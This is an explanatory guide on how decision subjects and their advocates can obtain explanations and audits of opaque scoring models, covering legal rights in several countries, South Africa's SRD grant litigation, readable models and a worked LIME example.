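# Explaining and auditing opaque AI models for people who cannot query them

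## Why people judged by a model cannot see how it decides

Banks, welfare offices, hospitals and insurers use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, a grant, a diagnosis or a bill. The person the decision is about, called the decision subject, usually learns little more than the result and often does not know that a model was involved. According to a story on the Rainforest Journalism Fund site, Rotterdam scored its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients for fraud risk, and government-backed auditors found that residents could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them.

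Explanation and audit are the two usual responses to an opaque model. An explanation gives the reasons for a model's output. In an audit, someone other than the model's operator systematically tests its behaviour over many cases. Many technical methods for both rely on query access, the ability to send the model inputs of one's choice and see the outputs. People judged by a model rarely have this access, and neither do most of the advocates, journalists and clinic managers who act for them.

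### What a model consists of

A model here is a calculation that turns facts about a case, called features, into an output. Features might include age, type of roof or number of late payments. The output may be an amount, a probability, a category or a piece of text. Numbers called weights determine how much each feature changes the output. In machine learning, a computer program sets the weights by working through past cases with known results (the training data) and adjusting the weights until the outputs are close to those results. The deploying institution, which is the agency, company or clinic that uses the model, then applies the finished weights to new people. It usually also chooses a cut-off at which the output triggers an action affecting them, and it can change that cut-off without changing the model.

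The simplest kind of model is a linear formula, in which each feature has one weight and the output is a sum. Take an invented proxy means test, a model that estimates a household's spending from visible facts (Kenya's formula for health insurance premiums is a real relative):

predicted monthly spending = 4,000 + 2,500 if the roof is iron + 3,000 if the household owns a motorcycle − 600 for each child

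Households below 8,000 qualify for help. A family with an iron roof, a motorcycle and two children comes to 4,000 + 2,500 + 3,000 − 1,200 = 8,300, and does not qualify. Anyone who has the formula can check this by hand. They can also see that the motorcycle added exactly 3,000, as it does for every household that owns one.

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about a person, with a value at the end of each path. A tree ensemble, such as Rotterdam's fraud model, adds up the values from many trees. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the model file, counted 315 input variables and 500 trees of up to nine questions each, or up to 4,500 questions for each risk score. Each tree corrects for the errors of the trees before it, and the program scales the total to a score between 0 and 1.

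A neural network consists of layers of small units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, transforms it and passes on the result. An input feature affects the output through many units, so no single weight shows its influence. A large language model is a neural network with billions of weights, trained to take in text as fragments of words and continue it. A caseworker who asks such a model why it recommended a refusal will get a fluent answer, but that answer is also generated text and may not accurately describe the calculation that produced the recommendation.

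### Three sources of opacity

Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the Machine "Thinks"* distinguishes three reasons why people cannot see how a model decides: deliberate secrecy by the company or state that runs it, readers' lack of technical knowledge, and complexity that even skilled readers cannot follow when they have the code. The distinction matters in practice because a legal demand can end secrecy without making the model any less complex.

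*Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) treats opacity as a relation between a system and a particular person. Opacity is "shallow" when the institution could find the reasons and only the person affected cannot, "standard" when the experts do not know them either, and "deep" when the experts could not possibly know them. A bank creates shallow opacity when it tells an applicant "the system has decided" but could look up why.

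Secrecy alone can make even a simple formula impossible to understand from outside. The family at 8,300 is told only that it does not qualify. It cannot tell that it missed by 300, or that the roof and the motorcycle counted. If the family has three children and the clerk entered two, the correct figure is 7,700 and it should have qualified, but nobody without the weights can see that this error is why it was denied the grant.

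Institutions defend secrecy mainly on two grounds, that people would game the system and that the model is a trade secret. New York City's school officials give both reasons for not telling parents how the admissions lottery works, according to Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*. Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure invites serious gaming only if four conditions hold together: the features are loose stand-ins for what the institution wants to know, people can change them, the change takes little money or effort, and it doesn't make the person any more eligible in fact. In the means test, hiding a motorcycle at a cousin's house meets all four conditions. Tearing off an iron roof does not, because it costs too much. So there may be a case for withholding one weight, but there is hardly any for withholding the choice of training data or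 the model's objective, which no applicant can manipulate. The trade-secret defence is weakest where a public agency designed the model itself, since the public has already paid for it. Cofone and Strandburg add that institutions and commentators often overstate technical opacity, and this seems plainly right for a means test or a points score.

The German credit bureau SCHUFA has introduced a score and published its weights. The score ranges from 100 to 999 and has twelve criteria, whose points a person can add up. The older method used about 250 data points, according to the law firm PwC Legal. For the payment defaults criterion, SCHUFA gives 264 points to a person with no default and 100 to a person who has settled one.

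People kept complaining that they could not understand their scores. The German federation of consumer organisations (vzbv) reviewed cases from March to May 2026 in *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026). One man had more than 300,000 euros available, no debts and a score of 695. Another asked what his flat had to do with his finances. Some had written to the bureau and received general remarks or no answer. The federation selected striking cases, so they do not show how common the problem is. Many of these people asked why moving house or changing banks should count at all, and they cannot learn the reason from a list of points. Some may also have been adding up a score that the company assessing them did not use. SCHUFA reported that only about 25 percent of the companies using its old industry scores had switched to the new one.

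Lack of technical knowledge matters more when the disclosed material is harder to read than twelve numbers. Pamuk warns in *Beyond Transparency* that technical disclosure gives power to AI experts from private companies far more than to citizens or officials, because the experts alone can interpret it. This warning probably also applies to advocates and journalists who interpret models for others.

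Complexity is the one source of opacity that neither disclosure nor education can remove. A second invented model, which scores loan applications using two features, shows why. The lender approves applications that score 50 or more.

| Applicant | No motorcycle | Motorcycle |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in town | 60, approved | 45, refused |
| Lives in a village | 40, refused | 65, approved |

Perhaps in the training data a motorcycle meant debt in town and a taxi business in the village. Whatever the cause, "your motorcycle counted against you" is true for a town applicant and false for a villager. If 625 of every 1,000 applicants live in town, the average effect of a motorcycle is zero (625 × −15 plus 375 × 25). A ranking of features by average effect would put it last, even though it decides the outcome for every applicant.

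A tree with two questions can produce this pattern, though a plain sum of separate weights cannot. Printing the whole table solves the problem here, but with twenty yes-or-no features the table would have more than a million cells. Rotterdam's model had 315 features, many with more than two values. Its builders could follow any one person through the trees and still be unable to say briefly and accurately what a feature does.

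The Rotterdam data contain a mild version of the effect. Lighthouse Reports calculated that being recorded as a woman raised the average score by 0.022 for people without children and by 0.018 for people with them. There are also two correct ways to describe the overall effect of gender. Women's actual scores averaged 0.01 higher than men's, but switching only the recorded gender in each file produced a gap of almost 0.02, because other characteristics that went along with gender had been hiding part of it. Explanations become even less clear-cut when a developer could have trained several equally accurate models that reach their decisions in different ways.

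### The ladder of access

How much an outsider can find out about how a model decides depends on their access to it. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, describe levels of access using terms from software testing. Black-box access lets someone query the system and see its outputs, grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access covers the full system. According to Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, developers' internal teams typically have white-box access, contracted auditors have grey-box access, regulators have either, and outside researchers, civil society and ordinary users have black-box access.

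That fits a chatbot, which anyone can question, but not a welfare model, because neither the claimant nor a charity can submit an invented household and see what the model decides. Covering such models requires two lower levels.

| Rung | What a person holds | In the means test | Who is usually there |
|---|---|---|---|
| One's own decision | A single result, perhaps with a stated reason | "Does not qualify" | Decision subjects |
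| Decision records | Past inputs and outputs, with no new questions | Results for 500 households, none of which happens to have a motorcycle and six children | Journalists and advocates after a successful request |
| Query access | Outputs for inputs of one's choice | Yes or no for any invented household | Outside auditors by agreement; frontline workers whose software lets them re-enter a case |
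| Scores or probabilities | The number behind each output | 8,300 | Contracted auditors; some frontline workers, for their own cases |
| Internals | Weights, code and intermediate values | The formula | Developers; sometimes regulators |

Scores reveal much more about a model than yes-or-no answers do. Someone who knows that the means test is linear and can see scores needs only four queries to recover it completely: an empty household (4,000), the same household with an iron roof (6,500), with a motorcycle (7,000) and with one child (3,400). Each difference from 4,000 is a weight. Someone who sees only yes-or-no answers would get "qualifies" for all four queries, because every score is under 8,000, and could not work out the weights from them.

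The ladder of access is a simplification. Decision records sometimes include scores, which makes them far more useful. Documentation, training data and the results of internal tests don't fit on the ladder. Casper and colleagues call access to these materials outside-the-box access, and a regulator may have a lot of it without ever having run the model. The deploying institution is not always at the top of the ladder, since an agency that bought its model from a vendor may see only the scores.

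### Explaining a decision, explaining a model, auditing outcomes

People who ask for "transparency" may have any of three questions in mind, and which rung is high enough depends on the question. The first is why the model gave a particular person a particular output. For a town applicant with a motorcycle, refused by the loan model with a score of 45, the answer is that the motorcycle, given the address in town, lowered the score from 60 to 45. The second is how outputs follow from inputs in general. Answering it means explaining the whole model, which the four-cell table does here. The third is how outputs fall across many people. An audit measures this, such as what share of villagers the lender approves compared with townspeople, or how many of the refused would have repaid, and it can succeed without anyone knowing why the model produces those outputs.

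Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The applicant may receive an accurate explanation of the decision even if the model rejects thousands of applicants who would have paid. A model that passes its audit may still have rejected this applicant because of a typing error.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how the access auditors need depends on the task. They trained 1,650 small models on synthetic data and simulated auditors who had to estimate the gap between two groups' average outputs. Going from 4 queries to 100 cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditor's tool was large enough. Access to more of the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between two averages of outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from outputs alone.

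Their next test included a dishonest developer, who sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only final predictions detected this no better than chance, however many queries they made, but did better once they could see raw scores and internal layers. These were toy models with five inputs, so the figures will not carry over to a benefits office, but the contrast probably will. This is fairly good news for people with little access to a model, who can compare groups from outputs alone as long as those outputs are genuine.

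The distinction between measuring a system's effects and finding their causes partly resolves a dispute about the minimum access an audit needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least query access, because outputs are evidence about the actual system and documents only describe it. Earlier that year, Casper and colleagues argued that queries alone are not enough, because a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still rely on biased reasoning, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs for those cases alone. Queries are suited to measuring effects, while this objection concerns causes and cheating. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) observes that most audits of online platforms have the same limit, since they infer behaviour from outputs and reveal little about the mechanism.

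### Why research on model internals does not reach the decision subject

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the parts of a neural network compute. Their methods require the weights and the values passing between layers, so they need the highest level of access. Progress in this field reduces complexity for people who already have the model, but it does not reduce secrecy. A claimant with a complete account of the network would still not know what the clerk typed in or where the agency set its cut-off.

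Even access to a model's internals leaves some questions unanswered. Lighthouse Reports approached dozens of cities, and after nearly two years only Rotterdam had handed over a working model and the code that built it. The city also released the training data by mistake. The reporters could change one characteristic for everyone in the data and see how the scores changed. But they could not determine whether the model wrongly flagged women more often than men, because they never received the labels showing which of those people investigators had found to have broken the rules.

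## Getting reasons and records from the institution that decided

Someone with only a refusal letter can still learn a good deal by writing to the institution that sent it. Asking in a certain order helps, because the first answers make it clearer what to ask for next, but appeal deadlines often force people to take several steps at once.

### The steps in order

An advocate first has to establish whether the institution used a model. A decision within seconds or a refusal worded exactly like other applicants' suggests that it did, and privacy notices or tenders for software can confirm it. A written question to the institution should be broad, because an official may honestly answer that the agency uses no AI when a computer compares applications with a database. It is harder to give a simple no to the question "Did any software score, rank, filter or check this application, and what result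 did it return?"

The next step is to ask the institution for its reasons. Institutions often just restate the result, for instance that the applicant "did not meet the criteria". The applicant can then write again to ask which criterion they failed, what value the institution recorded for it and what value would have been enough.

Requesting one's own data usually costs little and can settle the matter without any knowledge of the model. In the invented means test, the family that lost the grant through a clerk's error would find "children: 2" in a copy of its file, and the parents could see the mistake without access to the model's weights. The request should also cover data that the institution obtained from banks, tax offices or other agencies, which applicants have never had a chance to check.

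Records about the system as a whole usually require a separate request under an access-to-information law. These laws mostly cover documents that already exist, so asking for "the latest report on the model's accuracy" works better than asking "how accurate is the model?" If the agency says its vendor holds all the records, the advocate can ask for the contract, the manual and any tests the agency ran before it bought the system. Several short requests are better than one long one, because a dispute over access to the model's weights then won't delay the figures on appeals.

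It is safer to lodge the appeal at once than to wait for the answers. Under the rules of the South African grant described below, an applicant has 90 days to appeal, while a public body has 30 days to answer a request for records and can extend this by another 30. Someone who asks on day 40 may therefore get the records on day 100, ten days after the appeal deadline. The appeal can say that evidence will follow and ask whether the appeal body will consider it or only run the same check again.

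An ombudsman or data protection regulator costs little or nothing to approach and can often inspect material that the applicant is not allowed to see. In Kenya, an access request about the health insurance formula led to an order from the ombudsman. Going to court is the slowest and most expensive step, but a judge can compel an institution to answer, and one case can cover everyone the same rule affects.

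### What to request

In a credit-scoring dispute in Vienna, a court-appointed expert listed the minimum information the applicant needed: the personal data that went into the score, the formula, the value the company gave the applicant on each factor, and the ranges within which different people receive the same value. The expert also wanted the scores the company had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after, so that the applicant could check whether the explanation was accurate. The list appears in the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), and the table extends it to models in general.

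| Item to request | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The applicant's data as the model received them, with the source of each item | Finding typing errors, outdated entries and other people's data |
| The output, the cut-off and any reason code | Seeing how close the case was, such as 8,300 against 8,000 |
| All variables, with their definitions | Noticing what the model leaves out, and whether "income" includes a gift |
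| Weights, points or decision rules | Recalculating a simple model by hand; a large tree ensemble also requires the model file and someone who can run it |
| A description of the training data (who, where and when) and, if possible, the data | Judging whether the model learned from people like the applicant; with the data and the method, building a reconstructed model |
| Version numbers and the date of every change to the model or cut-off | Comparing only decisions that the institution made under the same rules |
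| Error counts, in total and by group | Working out how many eligible people the model turns away |
| Appeals lodged, decided and upheld, and the evidence considered | Seeing whether appeals correct mistakes |
| Past inputs and outputs, without names | Studying the model without query access |

An advocate with time for only three requests should probably ask for the applicant's data, the cut-off and the appeal figures, because the answers fit on a page and can be understood without a statistician.

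The best way to request error figures is as counts, because an institution can choose among several accurate percentages. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 6,000 of them qualify. The model approves 4,500 people who qualify and 500 who do not. It is wrong in 2,000 of 10,000 cases, so the institution can report an error rate of 20 percent. But the model rejects 1,500 of the 6,000 people who qualify, an exclusion error of 25 percent, and 30 percent of its 5,000 refusals are wrong.

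### Rights in the European Union and the United States

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. An institution may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can insist on human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The main gap is the word "solely", since an agency can argue that an official had the final say. The Court of Justice narrowed this gap in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, which held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

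The Court of Justice explained what "meaningful information" is in the Vienna dispute. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, whom the court calls CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found CK's credit standing insufficient. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and claimed trade secrecy for the rest. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this was not enough. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided that the agency had already complied, although it had told CK nothing more. CK sued again, and the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025, more than five years after CK first won.

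The explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company has to describe the "procedure and principles" it applied, so that people can tell which of their data it used, as MLex reported in *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). Handing over only an algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor easy to understand. The court suggested that a company could tell people how far different data would have changed the result. This is more useful to applicants than to anyone trying to verify the company's account, which is what the Vienna expert's list was meant to allow. An advocate should therefore ask for a readable explanation for the applicant, and separately ask the regulator or court to inspect the formula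 and a sample of scores.

The usual technical explanations probably would not satisfy lawyers. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts sample explanations of a fictional bank's credit decisions and asked them to respond as the bank's legal adviser. One type gave each feature a score for its contribution, another showed similar applicants who would have received a different result, and a third stated the decision as a rule. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and the researchers could not declare any of the methods compliant with the GDPR. The experts' views on whether an explanation was lawful depended closely on whether it would help customers exercise their rights. The study had nine questionnaires and six interviews, so it can identify problems but not show how common they are. It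 also assumed that the bank's explanations accurately described its model, which a real customer cannot take for granted.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a more explicit right to an explanation. If a decision seriously harms people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the deploying institution what role a high-risk AI system played in the procedure and what the main elements of the decision were. The decision need not be solely automated. It is less clear when this right takes effect. Amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026) move the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that control access to essential services, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Article 86 is in a different chapter from most of those rules,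 so an applicant could argue that it already applies. But it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, so it is safer to plan on December 2027. The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written by humans, so a fixed points formula may never fall under it.

The United States has no general right of this kind, but it has a strong rule for credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an applicant must state the specific principal reasons. It may not say only that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or a qualifying score. Lenders usually list up to four reasons, such as card balances that are too high for the credit limits. The applicant learns which factors mattered but not how much, or whether they mattered only in combination. In the invented loan model, "owns a motorcycle" would be an accurate reason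 for refusing the town applicant, but it would not tell them that owning a motorcycle helps a villager. The rule also does not help people turned away by a welfare office or hospital.

### Rights in Kenya, South Africa, Brazil and India

In Kenya, an institution that makes a significant decision about a person solely by automated means must tell them so in writing, under section 35 of the Data Protection Act of 2019. The person can then ask the institution to reconsider or to make a new decision that is not solely automated. Regulations from 2021 also require the institution to give meaningful information about the logic involved. The Access to Information Act of 2016 covers general records and requires an answer within 21 days, but only citizens can use it, so a refugee needs a Kenyan person or organisation to make the request.

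South Africans can use three laws. Section 71 of the Protection of Personal Information Act restricts solely automated decisions based on a profile of the person. Where it permits such decisions under a contract, the institution must explain enough of the underlying logic for the person to respond. The Promotion of Access to Information Act covers the records of public bodies, and those of private bodies if the requester needs them to protect a right. The Promotion of Administrative Justice Act may be the most useful when an agency gives no reasons. A person has 90 days to ask for written reasons, and if the agency doesn't provide them, a court will presume that it had no good reason unless the agency proves otherwise.

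Article 20 of Brazil's data protection law gives people the right to request a review of solely automated decisions and to receive clear information about the criteria and procedures. Since 2019 the law has not required a human to carry out the review, so a company could presumably review a decision by running the software again. If a company withholds the criteria as a trade secret, the national data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination.

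India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 contains no right to an explanation of an automated decision. People can ask for a summary of their data, but only from bodies that process it with their consent, which may exclude much of what welfare offices hold. The government published the rules in November 2025 and set this right to begin 18 months later. Customers of a private lender cannot use the older Right to Information Act, but it is more useful against the state. It requires public authorities to give reasons for administrative decisions to the people affected, and normally to answer requests for records within 30 days.

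### When the institution refuses

A company that claims a trade secret should have to show that the information is one. Under the EU's trade secrets directive, information qualifies if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A welfare agency that wrote its own eligibility rule will struggle to meet the second requirement because it has no competitors. Under recital 63 of the GDPR, even a genuine secret does not justify total refusal. In the Vienna case, the Court of Justice held that a company must submit the disputed material to the regulator or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. The court also found that Austria's data protection law conflicted with EU law by excluding access, as a rule, wherever it would compromise a business secret, as datenschutz notizen reports in *ECJ judgement on credit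 scoring*. Judges can protect genuine secrets by closing the hearing or letting only a few people read the documents, but the public then learns little about how the model works.

Privacy is a good reason to withhold other people's files, but not the applicant's own. Removing names from other people's files may not be enough to hide who they are, since in a village with 60 households anyone could recognise the one with eight children and an iron roof. An advocate can accept age bands and districts in place of exact ages and villages, or offer to run the analysis on the agency's own computer and take away only the totals.

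Agencies also fear that applicants will game the system. Even if a feature meets Cofone and Strandburg's four conditions, the agency can justify withholding only that feature's weight, not error counts, appeal figures or the date of the last update, which would not help anyone cheat. If the agency still refuses to release the current weights, it may agree to release those of a version it no longer uses.

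### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

The largest court case about these questions in a poor population concerns a system that consisted largely of automated checks, not a complex learned model. South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, during the pandemic, to pay unemployed adults 350 rand a month. More than 16 million people benefited at first, according to the North Gauteng High Court's judgment in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025). New regulations in April 2022 made applications online-only and limited the grant to people with monthly incomes of 350 rand or less. A later settlement with the civil society organisation Black Sash raised the income limit to 624 rand.

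The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checks each applicant against government databases on tax, unemployment insurance, student aid and home affairs, and asks banks how much money the applicant's account received that month. The regulations call these checks a proxy means test, although the bank check adds up deposits instead of estimating income from housing and possessions. SASSA counted every deposit as income. Suppose a woman's account receives 300 rand she earned washing clothes and 400 rand from her brother for their mother's medicine. The total of 700 rand is over the limit, so she loses that month's grant.

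Between March and April 2022, applications fell from over 15.8 million to just over 8.1 million, and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. In *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley attributes the fall in recipients to the new digital process. SASSA approved about 69 percent of applications in both months, which suggests that the immediate cause was the drop in applications rather than stricter checking. The online-only rule may have kept people away, but the income limit changed in the same month, and nobody can separate the two effects from these totals. By March 2023, with the higher limit, applications were back at 14 million, but SASSA approved only 8.3 million, or 59 percent.

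The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign #PayTheGrants challenged the regulations in court without needing the software. They brought 79 affidavits from applicants, according to the institute's *Historic judgment in SRD grant court case* (2025), and a 2021 research report which found that the unemployment data were more than one to two years old. The report estimated that the system wrongly rejected 35 percent of eligible people, or 4.5 million out of 13 million. The state complained that the litigants had avoided the review procedure, in which it would have produced a record and reasons for the regulations. The judge replied that the state had still had ample opportunity to give its reasons. The review procedure is probably the better choice for advocates who want the record itself.

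In its defence, the state argued that a programme of this size needs protection against fraud and that no other method proves income as reliably as bank data. It said that applicants without a smartphone could borrow one from a relative or their chief, and that leaving gifts and loans out of income would cost up to 60 billion rand a year. It also said that people whom the checks wrongly excluded could appeal, but conceded that the appeal was too narrow because applicants could not submit new evidence.

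On 23 January 2025, Judge Leonard Twala declared both checks and the online-only rule unconstitutional and ordered the government to accept new evidence on appeal. He accepted that safeguards were necessary and that the application form could ask about money received. But both sides agreed that the databases were unreliable, and SASSA had called the bank check a blunt instrument in its own reports. Twala defined income as money that a person regularly receives from work, business or investments. Under that definition, the woman in the example has an income of 300 rand and qualifies. Twala also concluded that the state had used the checks to keep eligible people out and save money, but the state denies this.

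In its appeal papers, described in *Government appeals ruling that R370 grant regulations are unconstitutional and unlawful* (allAfrica, 2026), the state makes a reasonable argument about gifts. Because the grant is monthly relief, someone who receives 1,000 rand in one month and nothing in the next should miss only the first month's payment. But the Treasury's own test is whether applicants can use the money to survive that month. Money they hold for someone else fails this test, but the bank check still counts it.

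The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The state's lawyers said about 15 million people were on the system and that processing their applications by hand would cause "administrative paralysis", as Damons (2026) reported in *South Africa: Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*. They acknowledged that outdated data could wrongly exclude people, but said applicants could appeal and have the data corrected. The judges asked why people who cannot afford a phone could not get help at a SASSA office. The state pointed to its self-help kiosks, which the litigants said existed only at some offices.

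Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* that the litigants' lawyer told the court that database errors may wrongly exclude as many as 33 percent of applicants, and that 99 percent of about a million appeals a month fail. Both figures come from the litigants. A third of all 15 million applicants would be about 5 million people. If the figure means a third of eligible people, as in the 2021 estimate, and all 8.5 million recipients are eligible, it would be about 4.2 million. Most appeals would fail if most first decisions were right, but they would also fail if the tribunal consulted the same faulty database. Comparing a few hundred rejected appeals with payslips and bank statements could show which explanation is correct.

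The Global Center on AI Governance, which the court admitted as a friend of the court (an outside party that may offer arguments), asked for a rule going beyond this grant. It argued that when an automated system refuses someone the support they need to survive, that person is entitled to individual reasons they can understand, and that a bare online rejection is not enough. The state argued that applicants already learn the reason and can have the database corrected.

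As of 25 November 2026, the court had still not ruled (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). About 8 million people receive the grant, now 370 rand a month, and the government has extended it to March 2028. If the state loses, it wants the court to suspend any finding of invalidity for at least 12 months, so the checks could continue for another year.

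## Explaining a decision when the model can be queried

Someone with query access can change one fact in a person's file, run the file through the model again and see whether the result changes. With enough queries, they can estimate how much each fact affected the result without seeing the model's code or weights. Using a test version of the software is safer, since entering an invented household in a live benefits system may create a real record.

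### Whether a readable model would do as well

If each feature changes the score by the same amount whatever else is in the file, as in the invented means test, an intermediary who sees scores can explain the model just by listing its weights. Such a list isn't enough for the invented loan model, because a motorcycle lowers the score in town and raises it in a village.

If the model is complex, the intermediary can ask whether the institution needs a complex one. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that institutions should use readable models for serious decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. An explanation that matched the model in every case would be equivalent to it and could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90 percent of cases, it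 is wrong for one person in ten, and that person has no way of knowing.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype each input with a 1 percent chance, independently of the others, about 73 percent of files contain at least one error. The score also ignores how serious the current charge is, and a judge could see that omission at once in a readable model. According to Rudin, three rules based on age and the number of past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS.

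Rudin argues that a readable model need not be less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful features such as age or late payments, although many developers assume it must be. In Rudin's work predicting electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team correct problems in the data, which improved the predictions significantly.

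Readable models are sometimes less accurate. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) describes two versions of a readable, deliberately compact model. The less accurate version had an average AUC of 0.9048 over 40 datasets, compared with 0.9174 for a popular tree ensemble. The AUC, which medical researchers call the C statistic, is the chance that a model ranks a random person who had the outcome above a random person who did not. Guessing gives 0.5. On average, this version puts about 13 more pairs in every 1,000 in the wrong order than the tree ensemble does.

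Other recent comparisons found smaller gaps. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained four kinds of model on about 11,700 stroke patients and tested them on patients who joined the same trial later. All the C statistics were between 0.789 and 0.794. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, reached 0.794 for both predicted outcomes, and the neural network reached 0.791 and 0.789.

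Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, compared ten models on survey answers from 442,067 Americans, some of whom had had a heart attack. On the main set of features, the AUCs ranged from 0.8395 to 0.8440. The readable model, an explainable boosting machine, reached 0.8430. It adds up one curve for each feature and a few combined effects for pairs of features. The researchers had first removed two features that doctors often record only after finding heart disease. Removing them lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, roughly eleven times the gap between the best model and the worst, so the choice of features mattered far more than the choice of model.

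The explainable boosting machine also does well across many datasets. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, it had the highest average AUC, 0.9188, compared with 0.9174 and 0.9168 for two tree ensembles. On the 24 real-world datasets, one of the tree ensembles was slightly ahead, with 0.9094 compared with about 0.908.

A model with a readable form may still be hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the curves in explainable boosting machines are often too irregular for practitioners to interpret or compare with what they know. Models with the same accuracy can also treat individuals differently. In the heart study, the scores of two large pre-trained models correlated at only 0.83 with those of the readable model, although their accuracy was almost the same. Replacing an opaque model with a readable one would therefore change the result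 for some people, sometimes for the worse.

There is less evidence for text. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built a language model that passes its calculations through concepts with human-readable names. On benchmarks, it performed on average within about 10 percent of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

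An institution that says it needs an opaque model for decisions based on tables of facts should be able to produce a test of a readable model on the same data. An advocate can ask for that test, and a clinic manager can require it before buying software. This doesn't help someone whom an institution has already refused using an opaque model. To help that person, an intermediary needs a way to explain the decision by querying the model.

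### LIME, step by step

The two most common methods are LIME and SHAP. Both produce a feature attribution, which gives each feature a score for its part in one output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). It relies on the idea that a complicated model may behave almost like a simple sum for cases close to the one in question, much as a small piece of a curve looks straight. It has four steps:

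1. Make many copies of the person's file and change some of the values in each.
2. Send every copy to the model and note the score.
3. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original. The usual weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. Fit a linear formula with a few features to the scores, so that the weighted sum of squared errors is as small as possible. The numbers in front of the features are the explanation.

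The invented loan model is small enough that this can be done by hand. The applicant lives in town, owns a motorcycle and scored 45, five points short of approval. Only four files are possible, and the table lists each file's weight for a wide neighbourhood and for a narrow one.

| File | Model's score | Wide | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town, motorcycle (the applicant) | 45 | 1 | 1 |
| Town, no motorcycle | 60 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
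| Village, motorcycle | 65 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Village, no motorcycle | 40 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The fitted formula gives the motorcycle −1.7 points and living in town −6.7 with the wide neighbourhood, and −11.4 and −16.4 with the narrow one. In the model itself, removing the motorcycle from this file adds 15 points and changing the address adds 20. The wide version makes the motorcycle look almost irrelevant, although it decided the case, because that version gives too much weight to villagers, for whom a motorcycle helps.

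A poor fit is a sign that the explanation may be unreliable. The wide formula accounts for only 12 percent of the weighted variation in the scores, and the narrow one for 75 percent. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no accurate linear formula if the model is highly irregular even close to the case, and they suggest showing users an estimate of the fit. The software calculates this number for each explanation, and an intermediary should check it before looking at the features.

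Two default settings also matter. According to the LIME documentation, the software sets the width of the neighbourhood to 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, regardless of the model. It draws the changed values of numerical features around the average of the training data, unless the user switches on an option to draw them around the person's own values. The software also needs data, or at least averages and frequencies, to make realistic changes. An advice centre that uses its own case files may get different scores, because its clients are not typical applicants.

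LIME changes the input at random, so two runs can give different results. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this uncertainty. A simple precaution is to run LIME ten times and leave out any feature whose score changes sign.

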